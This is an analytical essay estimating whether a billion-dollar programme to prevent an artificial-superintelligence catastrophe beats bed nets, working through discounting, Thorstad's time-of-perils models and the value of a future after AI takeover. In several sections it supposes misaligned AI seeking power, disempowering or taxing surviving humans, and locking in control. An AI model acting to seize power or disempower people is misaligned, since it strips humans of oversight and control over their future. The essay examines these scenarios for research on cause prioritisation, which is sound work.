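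Greaves and MacAskill note that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for conscious computers. Computers could therefore have moral status, but this doesn't show that the systems an ASI would build to run its factories would have it. Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, defines digital minds by observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. A system could presumably have all of these without feeling anything.

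The argument can still work if we are uncertain about moral status, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ASI's workforce has moral status, that the workforce would total 10^14 members over time, and that their lives would be half as good as those in a good future. The expected benefit is then 0.00001 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 million lives, at a cost of 20 dollars each.

On a narrow view, even certainty about moral status is not enough. The AIs that an ASI creates would not exist in the good future, so none of them is worse off for living under its rule unless its life is actually bad. The verdicts on what each catastrophe adds to the harm done to people alive today are:

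| View | Humans die out and the AIs feel nothing | A vast population has mediocre lives | A vast population has miserable lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Enormous loss | Enormous loss | Even greater loss |
| Wide view with the asymmetry | Nothing | Enormous loss | Even greater loss |
| Narrow view with the asymmetry | Nothing | Nothing | Enormous loss |

On all three views, it matters to prevent miserable lives, and Thomas likewise concludes that a great many theories support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. For a person-affecting funder, this favours safety work aimed at preventing catastrophes that cause lasting misery over work aimed at preventing extinction.

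The moral status of AIs also affects the estimates for totalists. Someone who uses the figure of 10^45 lives is assuming that digital minds count. To set Vc to zero for a galaxy full of an ASI's digital workers, they would have to argue that those particular minds are different or that their lives have no net value.

### Discounting the future

Another way to give future people less weight is to count wellbeing for less the later it occurs, which economists call pure time preference. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about 1/21,000 as much as the same benefit today (1 ÷ 1.01^1000). Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails with even a modest positive rate.

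They are right if humanity stays on Earth. Ten billion lives per century means 100 million births a year, and at a discount rate of 1%, all future births together are worth only 100 million ÷ 0.01 = 10 billion lives. The programme then saves 100,000 discounted future lives and 82,000 present ones at about $5,500 each, which makes it slightly less cost-effective than bed nets. The two are equally cost-effective at a discount rate of about 0.6%.

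But discounting reduces the value of a long future much more than that of a crowded one. If 85 trillion digital minds were running on Earth a century from now, and their successors carried on indefinitely, they would still be worth more than 30 trillion lives at a discount rate of 1% a year. The programme would then cost about three dollars per life. A Solar System with 10^19 people per century would have to be about 2,100 years away for discounting to reduce its value to that of the Earthbound future. So Greaves and MacAskill may concede too much if ASI would soon make very large populations possible.

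The case for a zero discount rate is that the date of a benefit or harm seems to have no moral importance. Greaves and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. A discount rate of 1% favours saving the one, because the 90-year gap divides the value of the later rescue by about 2.4. It makes sense to discount money, because people will probably be richer later and an extra pound will matter less to them, but pain is just as bad in a later century. *How to neglect the long term*, by Wilkinson, lists Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit among the defenders of impartiality across time. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of experts on discounting in which 38% agreed with a zero rate.

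One argument for a positive rate is that people are impatient, and a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. That may be a reason to let people discount their own future, but it is a weaker reason to discount the suffering of people who can't vote yet. Another argument, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that a zero rate could require each generation to save an unreasonable share of its income for later ones. This is a real problem, but a limit on how much morality can demand of anyone would solve it more directly than claiming that later people matter less. Economists also discount for the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy a benefit, but the estimate of Vs should already include that probability.

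Partiality is probably a better reason than the date for giving future people less weight. Most of us think that parents may favour their own children, and perhaps a generation may similarly favour its contemporaries. Unlike a discount rate, this need not keep shrinking the value of later lives, since someone born in 10,000 years is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 1,000. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible degree of partiality would defeat their argument. At 10^14 future lives, the programme still matches nets if one contemporary counts for as much as 6,000 future people, which is more partiality than most people would defend. It would be more damaging to the argument if all future generations together could never count for more than the people now alive. The programme would then be worth at most 164,000 lives, and nets would be better however large the future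 was.

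## Checking whether humanity would survive for long afterwards

The estimate of one dollar per life for the billion-dollar programme assumes that humanity would survive for about another million years if it avoided an ASI catastrophe. But an engineered pandemic or a war might end humanity a century or two later, and there would then be billions of future lives instead of 10^14. So Vs has to account for every other catastrophe that could follow, which can make Vs far smaller.

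### The same risk in every century

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Each century of human life has a value v, each century brings the same probability r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again. The value V of the future is therefore:

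V = (1 − r) × (v + V), which gives V = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Surviving this century is worth v + V, which simplifies to v ÷ r. This is Vs − Vc in the formula, with Vc at zero. An absolute cut in this century's risk is then worth:

Δp × v ÷ r

If a programme instead removes a fraction f of this century's risk, then Δp = f × r. The two r's cancel, and the programme is worth f × v.

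Both results imply that a higher risk does not make safety work more valuable, which is counterintuitive. An absolute cut of a given size is worth a hundred times less when r is 20% than when it is 0.2%. The value of a relative cut doesn't depend on r, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. This is because r is the risk in each later century as well as this one. Someone who puts r at 20% has to expect about five centuries of human life in total, including this one, even if humanity survives to 2100.

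For the running example, suppose that each century contains 10 billion lives:

| Risk in every century | Lives at stake (v ÷ r) | Lives the programme saves | Cost per life | Compared with nets at 4,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 500,000 | $2,000 | 2 times cheaper |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 10 million | $100 | 40 times cheaper |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 100 million | $10 | 400 times cheaper |
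| 0.01% | 10^14 | 1 billion | $1 | 4,000 times cheaper |
| 1 in 2.5 million | 2.5 × 10^16 | 250 billion | Less than half a cent | 1 million times cheaper |

The programme still beats nets at a constant risk of 20% per century, and the two are equal at 40%, so the simple model doesn't undermine the claim that the benefits exceed the costs. But it casts doubt on the claim that the programme is a million times better than the alternatives, which would require an Earthbound humanity to keep its risk below 1 in 2.5 million per century.

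Thorstad then lets later centuries be more valuable than this one, since they may hold more people or better lives. Under linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one. Under quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much, and under cubic growth a thousand times. A programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk is then worth:

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
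|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes every programme more valuable, but it adds far more value if the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive into the later, more valuable centuries. Still, cubic growth would reduce the cost per life in the running example to about three dollars even at a constant risk of 20%.

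Growth would be cubic if people settled space in all directions at a steady speed, since the volume they occupy would grow with the cube of the time. Thorstad doubts that this would happen. Demographers expect the population to shrink, and a civilisation settling space would need to be unusually committed to expansion for a very long time. It would also need to start soon, because at a risk of 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving a hundred.

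An action might also lower the risk in every later century, but this helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century, to 18%, is worth five ninths of a century. Cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries.

### Assumptions behind the larger estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that several well-known estimates ignore later risk. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives requires humanity to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century has to be below about 2 in a million. Even Bostrom's reduction of "one millionth of one percentage point" could require an enormous improvement in every century if it means a higher chance of surviving all ten million. People alive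 today have little control over most of those centuries.

Later generations would have to cooperate too. A generation that runs a 10% risk of extinction cancels out the gains from roughly 100,000 generations that each cut their risk by one in a million. Each generation bears only a small part of the loss from extinction, and none can punish its successors for being careless.

Bostrom can be read more charitably as assuming that humanity would be safe for a billion years once it got past some near-term danger. A small cut in that danger would then be worth 100 million lives. The arithmetic is correct, but the premise that humanity would be safe afterwards needs its own evidence.

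The second mistake that Thorstad describes is to reduce one danger and forget the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending 250 billion dollars to lower the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. Thorstad recalculates their results with a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, and then also assumes that the spending lowers the risk only in this century:

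| Estimate of the biological risk | Original cost per year of life | With a 20% total risk | With effects in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Middle | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

He compares these figures with about 100 dollars per year of life for the best global health work. Only the highest estimate of the biological risk ever does better than that once he includes the other dangers, and it no longer does so when the effect lasts for one century. (His third mistake is to assume that populations will grow as large as their resources allow.)

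The same correction applies to ASI. A programme that prevents an ASI catastrophe does nothing to stop a later pandemic, unless surviving the arrival of ASI also changes how well humanity can deal with pandemics.

### How long the danger lasts

Pessimists about present risk can still believe in a long future if they accept the time of perils hypothesis: existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad adds this to the model. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and falls to a lower level afterwards. Let Vsafe be the value of the future once the risk has fallen. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth:

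f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × Vsafe

The first part is the extra value within the dangerous period, which never exceeds the value of one century of human life. Nearly all the value has to come from the second part, which depends on humanity surviving the remaining dangerous centuries.

The formula gives these results for a 20% risk during the dangerous period. The second column assumes a later risk of 0.1% per century, and the last three columns apply the same model to the running example.

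| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk | Cost per life if later risk is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20v | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 2 | 16v | $120 | $12 | $1.25 |
| 5 | 8.3v | $230 | $24 | $2.40 |
| 10 | 2.8v | $560 | $72 | $7.40 |
| 20 | 0.4v | $1,600 | $520 | $67 |
| 50 | 0.1v | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,900 |

If only this century is dangerous, the programme saves a life for about ten dollars. If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, saving a life costs as much as it would if the danger never ended, and how safe the world would be afterwards hardly affects that cost.

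*High risk, low reward* illustrates this with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life would follow, it is worth giving up a lot to be safer on Saturday. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do on Saturday, and they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

A programme's value also depends on how long its effects last. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to single years and gives the example of a law restricting AI computing power that a new government repeals after five years. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.22% for a century and 0.01% after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is then worth about 29 years of human life at today's level. If the risk stayed at 0.22%, the same law would be worth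 two and a half years.

### Wisdom, space and wealth

The time of perils hypothesis needs a reason why the risk would fall. Pessimists usually say the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. As Thorstad points out, later technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise.

Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to work out how much particular virtues could achieve. Suppose humanity becomes united, so that large countries stop caring only about their own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its government would then consider preventing extinction about 25 times as important. For China or India, the factor would be only about six. These are big changes, but the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

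Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but that would hardly reduce the total existential risk. Ord puts the total at 1 in 6 over the next century and all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. A hostile ASI that controlled the Earth could presumably destroy or take over a colony on Mars too. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they won't be possible for a long time.

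The most detailed argument comes from an economics paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). It starts with a model in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If some levels of technology are dangerous, people are safer passing through them quickly. Stopping at a dangerous level would eventually lead to catastrophe, because the same risk would recur every year.

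They then add a planner who can give up some consumption to make technology safer. As in Jones's model of AI and growth, safety becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety at first, and then a growing share of what people could consume. The risk first rises and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern some economists have proposed for pollution.

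Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if extra consumption loses value faster than it does under logarithmic utility. In the main simulation, this condition is met, the economy grows by 2% a year, and the present risk is 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about 25 years and then declines towards zero, and the chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe forever is about 65%. If that is right, later man-made risks lower Vs by only about a third. By comparison, a constant risk of 20% per century lowers Vs from 10^14 lives to 50 billion, a factor of 2,000.

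Thorstad raised two objections to an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. The first was that the main source of danger in that version was consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology itself. The newer model lets advances in technology raise the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism. Thorstad also objected that real governments do not behave like the ideal planner, because each country would rather let others pay for safety and politicians have elections to win. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their results.

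*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes another reason for doubt. People who expect extinction have less incentive to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. A very dangerous period could therefore weaken the incentive to make the investments that are supposed to end it.

The model is also less informative about ASI than about other technologies. Its clearest results concern dangers that last as long as the technology exists, as with nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from introducing the technology, stopping can be the safest course, and the effect of faster growth is ambiguous. A 2025 version of the paper concludes that if some risky technology already exists, total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate. That is an argument against halting technology in general, but it has little bearing on a research programme that costs 1 billion dollars and leaves the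 rest of the economy alone. The authors support targeted measures of that kind.

### How ASI could end the danger

Another argument is that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* but leaves it aside because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper. This version of the hypothesis is the most important one for a programme that aims to prevent an ASI catastrophe, because the programme matters most in worlds where ASI arrives.

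Part of the argument is that humanity may face the danger from ASI only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes this danger from that of nuclear war, which lasts as long as the weapons exist. If ASI turns out to be impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, the danger may be over. A forecast could still show a high risk for many centuries if nobody knew when ASI would arrive, but that would not mean that humanity had to face the danger again in each century.

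This is not enough to make the future long. AI accounts for 10 percentage points of Ord's 1 in 6 risk, which leaves about 7% from everything else. If that 7% recurred in every later century, surviving this one would give humanity an expected future of about 14 centuries, and the programme would save a life for about 700 dollars. That is less than the 1,700 dollars it would cost if the full 1 in 6 recurred, but far more than ten dollars.

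So ASI also has to reduce the other risks. Carl Shulman, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, expects that aligned AI "blocks threats from misaligned AI (and many other things)". It might detect a new pathogen within hours, design a vaccine the same day, and watch for anyone trying to build a weapon that could kill everyone. It could speed up space settlement, which would spread humanity beyond the reach of most disasters much sooner than Thorstad assumes. It could also make safety permanent through lock-in, after which values, institutions or the distribution of power stay fixed for a very long time. Human institutions decay as people die and successors with different views replace them, but an AI could in principle copy its goals exactly and check the copies for errors.

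David Bernard, writing for Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that a strong version of this argument may need. They fall into four groups:

- **The risk is high now.** It will be possible to build AI that plans and acts strategically. Developers will have strong reasons to deploy it. Aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI. Some misaligned systems will seek power, and some of those will permanently disempower humanity. Other dangers are serious but won't destroy humanity first.
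- **Aligned AI makes the world safe.** It can solve the other existential risks. It also removes the risk from misaligned AI, stays aligned indefinitely and never comes under the control of bad actors. No unknown danger defeats it.
- **The future is large and good.** Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. Human lives are good, animal lives are not too bad, and digital minds matter and have lives that are not too bad. Humanity doesn't meet aliens.
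- **Morality gives this future great weight.** The value of separate lives adds up, and future lives count for nearly as much as present ones.

If each of the 18 premises independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Bernard warns that these numbers mean little, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated.

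The product also overstates the doubt about how long humanity would survive, because only the five premises about aligned AI concern that question. Most of the first group belongs in the estimate of p, and most of the last two groups belong in the value of a life or of a century. If the five premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 24% at 75% each and 3% at 50% each. Someone with those credences should probably put it higher, because an AI that could prevent every pandemic could probably also stop a rival AI.

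The weakest of the five is probably that aligned AI stays aligned indefinitely. For the later risk to be 0.1% per century, the chance that the system fails, drifts from its goals or falls into the wrong hands has to stay at about 1 in 100,000 a year for an average of 100,000 years. No institution has come close to that. ASI would also speed up technological change. If new weapons became easier to invent than to defend against, the world could become more dangerous even if the ASI did what people wanted.

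Preventing every attempt to build a catastrophic weapon might also require a system that watches everyone all the time and has the power to stop them. Many people would refuse to accept this. A power strong enough to protect humanity from all other dangers could itself be the entrenched dictatorship that the programme is meant to prevent, and humanity might then survive for millions of years in a future that is not worth very much.

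### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Thorstad also doubts that AI will become vastly more intelligent than people in a short time. The usual argument for this is that an AI could improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself further, and so on. Harris summarises Thorstad's reply, a paper called *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Its reasons for doubt include these:

- Good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but by one estimate the productivity of the research behind this fell by a factor of 18.
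- Progress needs many components, and the slowest of them can hold up the rest.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits.
- Better hardware doesn't bring equal gains in intelligence. Chips in 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

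One reader replied that standard models of economic growth can predict accelerating progress even if ideas get much harder to find, as long as AI can do most useful work and its output can pay for more AI. The response was that diminishing returns are only one reason for scepticism and that the main arguments for an explosion are still weak.

AI progress in 2026 has weakened some of these doubts. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, and they have solved famous mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. When AI does the research, research effort can grow along with its abilities, which may make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Progress has also continued despite the modest returns to better hardware. The arguments about bottlenecks and physical limits remain stronger. Research can speed up a lot and then stall because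 of a shortage of chips or electricity, so faster progress over a year or two doesn't show that an explosion has begun.

But the argument that ASI could end the time of perils only requires safe ASI to arrive before humanity has gone through many dangerous centuries, with or without an intelligence explosion. If safe ASI takes two centuries to arrive instead of one, the cost per life in the running example rises only from $10 to $12.

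Doubts about whether ASI will arrive affect p as well as the length of the future, because if it never arrives, the programme has no ASI catastrophe to prevent. In the worlds where the programme makes a difference, somebody has built a system that could have overpowered humanity, and it would be odd to assume that a safe system of similar ability could do little about pandemics. But the ability to overpower humanity doesn't guarantee the ability to protect it, since protection has to succeed every time and an attack only once.

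### Effects that fade

Even if the programme prevents a catastrophe, later events might erase the difference it made. Humanity might die out for some other reason, or, had the catastrophe happened, a new civilisation might have arisen and done much the same things. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) represents all such events by a constant yearly probability that something cancels the effect.

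The paper compares two ways to spend $1 million. One buys 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The paper assumes that people would then settle the stars in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each settled star would be worth 5% as much as the Earth. On these assumptions, the second option is better if the yearly probability of a cancelling event is below 0.0135%, or about 1.3% per century.

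Thorstad thinks this pace is far too fast, because settlers who find plenty of land and resources have little reason to leave. If they take a thousand years to fill each planet, and the next one is five light years away, the threshold falls to about 0.15% per century. At the old threshold of 1.3%, the certain benefit is then 500 times better.

These thresholds don't carry over to the running example. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that Tarsney deliberately makes assumptions unfavourable to long-term work, including about how easy the risk is to reduce. The 1.3% threshold implies that 1 million dollars raises the chance of survival by only about 2 in 100 trillion. The running example assumes an effect about half a million times larger for the same money, so the programme can do better than nets even at a much higher rate of cancelling events. A critic who accepts Tarsney's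 figure instead would have a powerful objection to the programme, but the objection would be to the assumed value of Δp.

Tarsney also considers uncertainty about the rate. On some plausible views, the rate is probably too high for long-term work to be worthwhile, and the work's expected value comes mainly from a small chance that the rate is very low. Tarsney concludes that the case for such work looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

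### A modest chance of lasting safety

A person who is unsure how dangerous the future will be should average the value of the future across the possibilities, rather than averaging the risks first. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the example of two economists, Nicholas Stern, who used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought this was at least ten times too high. At 0.1% humanity lasts for 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01% for 10,000. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should therefore expect 5,500 years. Using the average risk of 0.055% would give only about 1,800 years.

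The possibility of low risk affects the argument about the time of perils in the same way. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival, whether a benign ASI, the settlement of space or some development nobody has foreseen. When a reader asks why the chance should be 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, the author replies that this is a subjective judgement, but 0.5% seems too low.

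Suppose that the risk falls to a low level after this century with some probability, and otherwise stays at 20% forever. The running example then gives:

| Chance that the risk falls | Cost per life if it falls to 0.1% per century | If it falls to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,700 | $10 |
| 1% | $670 | $1 |
| 10% | $96 | 10 cents |

With a 10% chance of lasting safety, the programme is about 40 times better than nets even if the later risk is as high as 0.1%. This seems a good answer to anyone who uses Thorstad's model to argue that the programme is no better than ordinary charity. To keep the cost close to $2,000, they would have to be very confident that the risk will stay high. The arguments against the time of perils don't justify that much confidence, because they show only that nobody has made a convincing case that the risk will fall.

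However, the calculation depends on the chance of lasting safety in worlds that only just escape an ASI catastrophe. These worlds may be less safe than average, for instance because their developers were careless or their governments did not cooperate. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of lasting safety overall might reasonably give these worlds only 1%, which would raise the cost per life from $96 to $670 if the later risk is 0.1%.

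The strongest claim, that the programme is a million times better than nets, still fails if humanity has 10 billion lives per century. With a 10% chance of lasting safety, the claim would require the later risk to be about 1 in 25 million per century. Humanity would then last 2.5 billion years on average, more than twice as long as the Earth is likely to stay habitable.

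## Comparing the future with and without an AI catastrophe

Vs is large if avoiding an ASI catastrophe leads to a long future, but the formula multiplies Δp by Vs − Vc, so the result also depends on Vc, the value of the future after the catastrophe. Most of the results so far have set Vc to zero, which is reasonable for an asteroid that leaves a lifeless planet but much less obviously so for an ASI that goes on to settle space and build other minds.

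If the human future would hold 10^14 lives, the billion-dollar programme gives these results for different values of Vc:

| Vc as a share of Vs | Value of the programme, in lives | Cost per life | Compared with nets at 4,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100% (as bad as the human future is good) | 2 billion | $0.50 | 8,000 times cheaper |
| 0% | 1 billion | $1 | 4,000 times cheaper |
| 50% | 500 million | $2 | 2,000 times cheaper |
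| 90% | 100 million | $10 | 400 times cheaper |
| 99.975% | 250,000 | $4,000 | Equal |
| 150% | −500 million | | Does harm |

The estimated value is so large that halving the gain makes little difference to the comparison with nets. The AI-run future would have to be worth 99.975% as much as the human one for Vc alone to make the programme only as good as nets. But if Vc is greater than Vs, the programme does harm, and the harm grows with the size of the future. So a rough estimate of Vc is enough if, and only if, we are confident that the human future is better.

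### AI successors

Machines that feel nothing add no wellbeing to Vc, but if an ASI's machines have good lives, Vc is positive and could be very large.

Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that alignment work is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian. In his view, applying Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* to AI confuses existential risk with the risk that another form of life replaces humanity. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm, so it may arise in most sophisticated minds. An AI with a silly goal could enjoy achieving it, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches. AIs trained on human writing will also probably absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

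Barnett also doubts that people would use the universe well by utilitarian standards. Few of them want to fill it with happy beings. They are having fewer children, and they mostly create other conscious creatures, such as farm animals, to use them. They also like to preserve wild land, even where it could hold data centres full of happy minds.

Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, is more doubtful about AI successors. He thinks comparing AIs to companies is just as accurate as comparing them to children, as people tend to do, and suggests imagining an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some analogue of profit. He also separates whether an AI's experiences matter from whether it wants good things. The second question matters more in the long run, because the AI's preferences will shape everything that comes after it. He warns that developers will be able to make systems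 that seem very sympathetic, which could lead people to hand the universe to the wrong ones.

He still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning he would rather put them in charge than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, such a successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned future. If forced to guess, he would say that the possibility of good successors recovers 25% of the expected value that unaligned AI would otherwise lose, though he thinks further reflection could move this to 0% or above 90%. At 25%, the cost per life in the running example rises from $1 to $1.33.

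In the discussion of Barnett's post, one critic used a toy model to explain why unaligned AI should look worse from almost any moral standpoint. Imagine a million possible sets of values, all of which use human moral concepts. People hold a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives each of those thousand equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number S of the million, drawn at random. The chance that yours is among them is S/1,000,000, and its weight would then be 1/S, so its expected weight is:

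S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

By this measure, the aligned future is a thousand times better. The result depends on the random draw, the assumption Barnett rejects. If there were a 50% chance that an unaligned AI would inherit the human mixture of values from its training data, the aligned future would be only about twice as good.

Barnett also replies that new generations of people bring new values, and nobody regards that as a catastrophe. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would be happy to grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would with human children who don't share his exact values. The critic answered that he has far more in common with future people than with an AI, and that some humans became utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy. This seems right, but it supports lowering the estimate of Vc, not setting it to zero.

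Another critic thinks the dispute should focus on deliberate efforts to create wellbeing. Computing power used to create the best possible lives might produce far more wellbeing than the same power used for ordinary work, where any happiness is a side effect. Nearly all the value would then come from those who set out to create such lives, even if they are a small minority. Some people already say they want to do this, and we know much less about what an unaligned AI would want. Barnett sees no reason to ignore the happiness that people or AIs pursue for themselves, and adds that a huge population of unaligned AIs might have more of it than a small population of rich humans.

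Some philosophers think that more than wellbeing matters here. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses the view that humanity's existence is valuable in itself, in addition to the welfare of future lives. Someone who holds this view could regret humanity's replacement even by happier beings. Barnett calls the wish to preserve the species for its own sake speciesist and thinks this is a decent reason to reject it.

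*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that belief in worthy AI successors will spread because it relieves the distress of thinking about AI risk. Even if this is true, it isn't evidence for or against the successors having good lives.

### Suffering on a vast scale

Vc could also be far below zero. Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible events that would cause suffering on a much larger scale than anything in history. An ASI could bring one about without malice. Pain is widespread among vertebrates, presumably because it guides behaviour effectively. An ASI that builds huge numbers of worker agents might make them able to feel pain too, if that were the working design that needed the fewest resources. Humans evolved empathy because they depended on one another, but an ASI without rivals would not need others in this way.

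The size of this risk depends on what suffering requires. If fairly simple programs can suffer, an indifferent ASI would create a great deal of suffering by accident, but there might be very little if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness. It is also unclear whether advanced agents would need pain. A system that can work out the consequences of damage has a good reason to avoid it even without pain, though something like fear or stress might still be useful.

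Deliberate cruelty could cause much more suffering with the same resources. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider minds designed for extreme happiness or extreme misery, whether out of altruism, sadism or strategy. They expect far more of these minds to be happy than miserable. An agent with unfamiliar values would most likely care about things we regard as neutral, because there are vastly more ways for values to differ from ours than to be their exact opposite.

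That argument is weaker for an AI that has absorbed only part of human morality. A system whose only goal is to keep the human species alive might do so for a very long time in conditions nobody would choose. Such a future could be worse than extinction, so partial success at alignment is not always better than complete failure.

### People who survive without power

An ASI might also take control without killing anyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* models an ASI that cares nothing for people but wants something they own, such as zinc for making paperclips. It prefers stealing to trading, and trading to being caught and punished, so it trades as long as people can punish theft. The paper then takes away people's defences one by one:

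- If people can't punish an ASI but can move to the territory of a rival one, it takes less from them so that they will stay.
- If they can't leave, a patient ASI still takes only part of what they make, because people who lose everything stop producing.
- If the ASI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and the ASI has to pay in advance for anything more.

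The worst outcome requires an ASI that is short-sighted and that people can neither punish nor escape, so it is wrong to assume that a powerful and selfish system must destroy us. However, punishment, escape and the ASI's foresight each protect people only if the ASI wants what they produce. An ASI with good robots could probably get more zinc by clearing people off the land and doing the mining itself, and it would then have no reason to keep the people it taxes alive.

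People could also lose their bargaining power without any takeover. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises an article in which David Duvenaud warns that AI could quietly outcompete humans in every part of society. Human labour would then be worth little to anyone, including an ASI that was willing to trade.

How close human survival brings Vc to Vs depends on the size of the future humanity lost. If we would have stayed on Earth anyway, and life under the ASI is half as good, Vc is half of Vs. But if we would have settled space and had 10^24 descendants, even 10^14 perfectly happy people on Earth would preserve only one ten-billionth of that future. For someone who relies on the larger figure, whether the ASI spares us matters far less than what it does with the rest of the galaxy.

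### If another civilisation comes later

Even if extinction left no minds behind, the universe might not stay empty. Earth will stay habitable long enough for another intelligent species to evolve, and aliens might eventually settle our part of space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect us to prefer a human future to these alternatives, because our values probably depend partly on human biology and culture.

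Suppose the human future is worth 100 points. If humanity dies out, there is a 50% chance that another civilisation will use the same region of space, and its future would be worth 60 points. Vc is then 30 points, and preventing the extinction gains 70 points instead of 100.

This correction doesn't apply to an ASI that expands, because it would also take the space that later civilisations could have used. If it feels nothing, Vc is zero and preventing the takeover is worth the full 100 points. An expanding ASI without moral value could therefore be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, which is the opposite of what Barnett's argument suggests.

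### Averaging the cases

Vc is the average of all these outcomes, weighted by how likely each is if a catastrophe occurs. The figures below are invented, on a scale where Vs is 100:

| What follows the catastrophe | Probability | Value | Contribution to Vc |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minds, now or later | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| AIs with good lives | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| AIs that suffer on a vast scale | 5% | −100 | −5 |
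| People who survive without power | 15% | 20 | 3 |
| Another civilisation later on | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **15** |

The programme keeps 85% of its value and costs $1.18 per life. But the values in the table stay between −100 and 100, and the real values might fall outside that range. If the suffering AIs were ten times as numerous, their future would be worth −1,000 and Vc would fall to −30, so the programme would be worth more than if Vc were zero. If the happy AIs were ten times as numerous, their future would be worth 600 and Vc would rise to 123. The programme would then do harm, even though happy successors have only a 20% chance of appearing.

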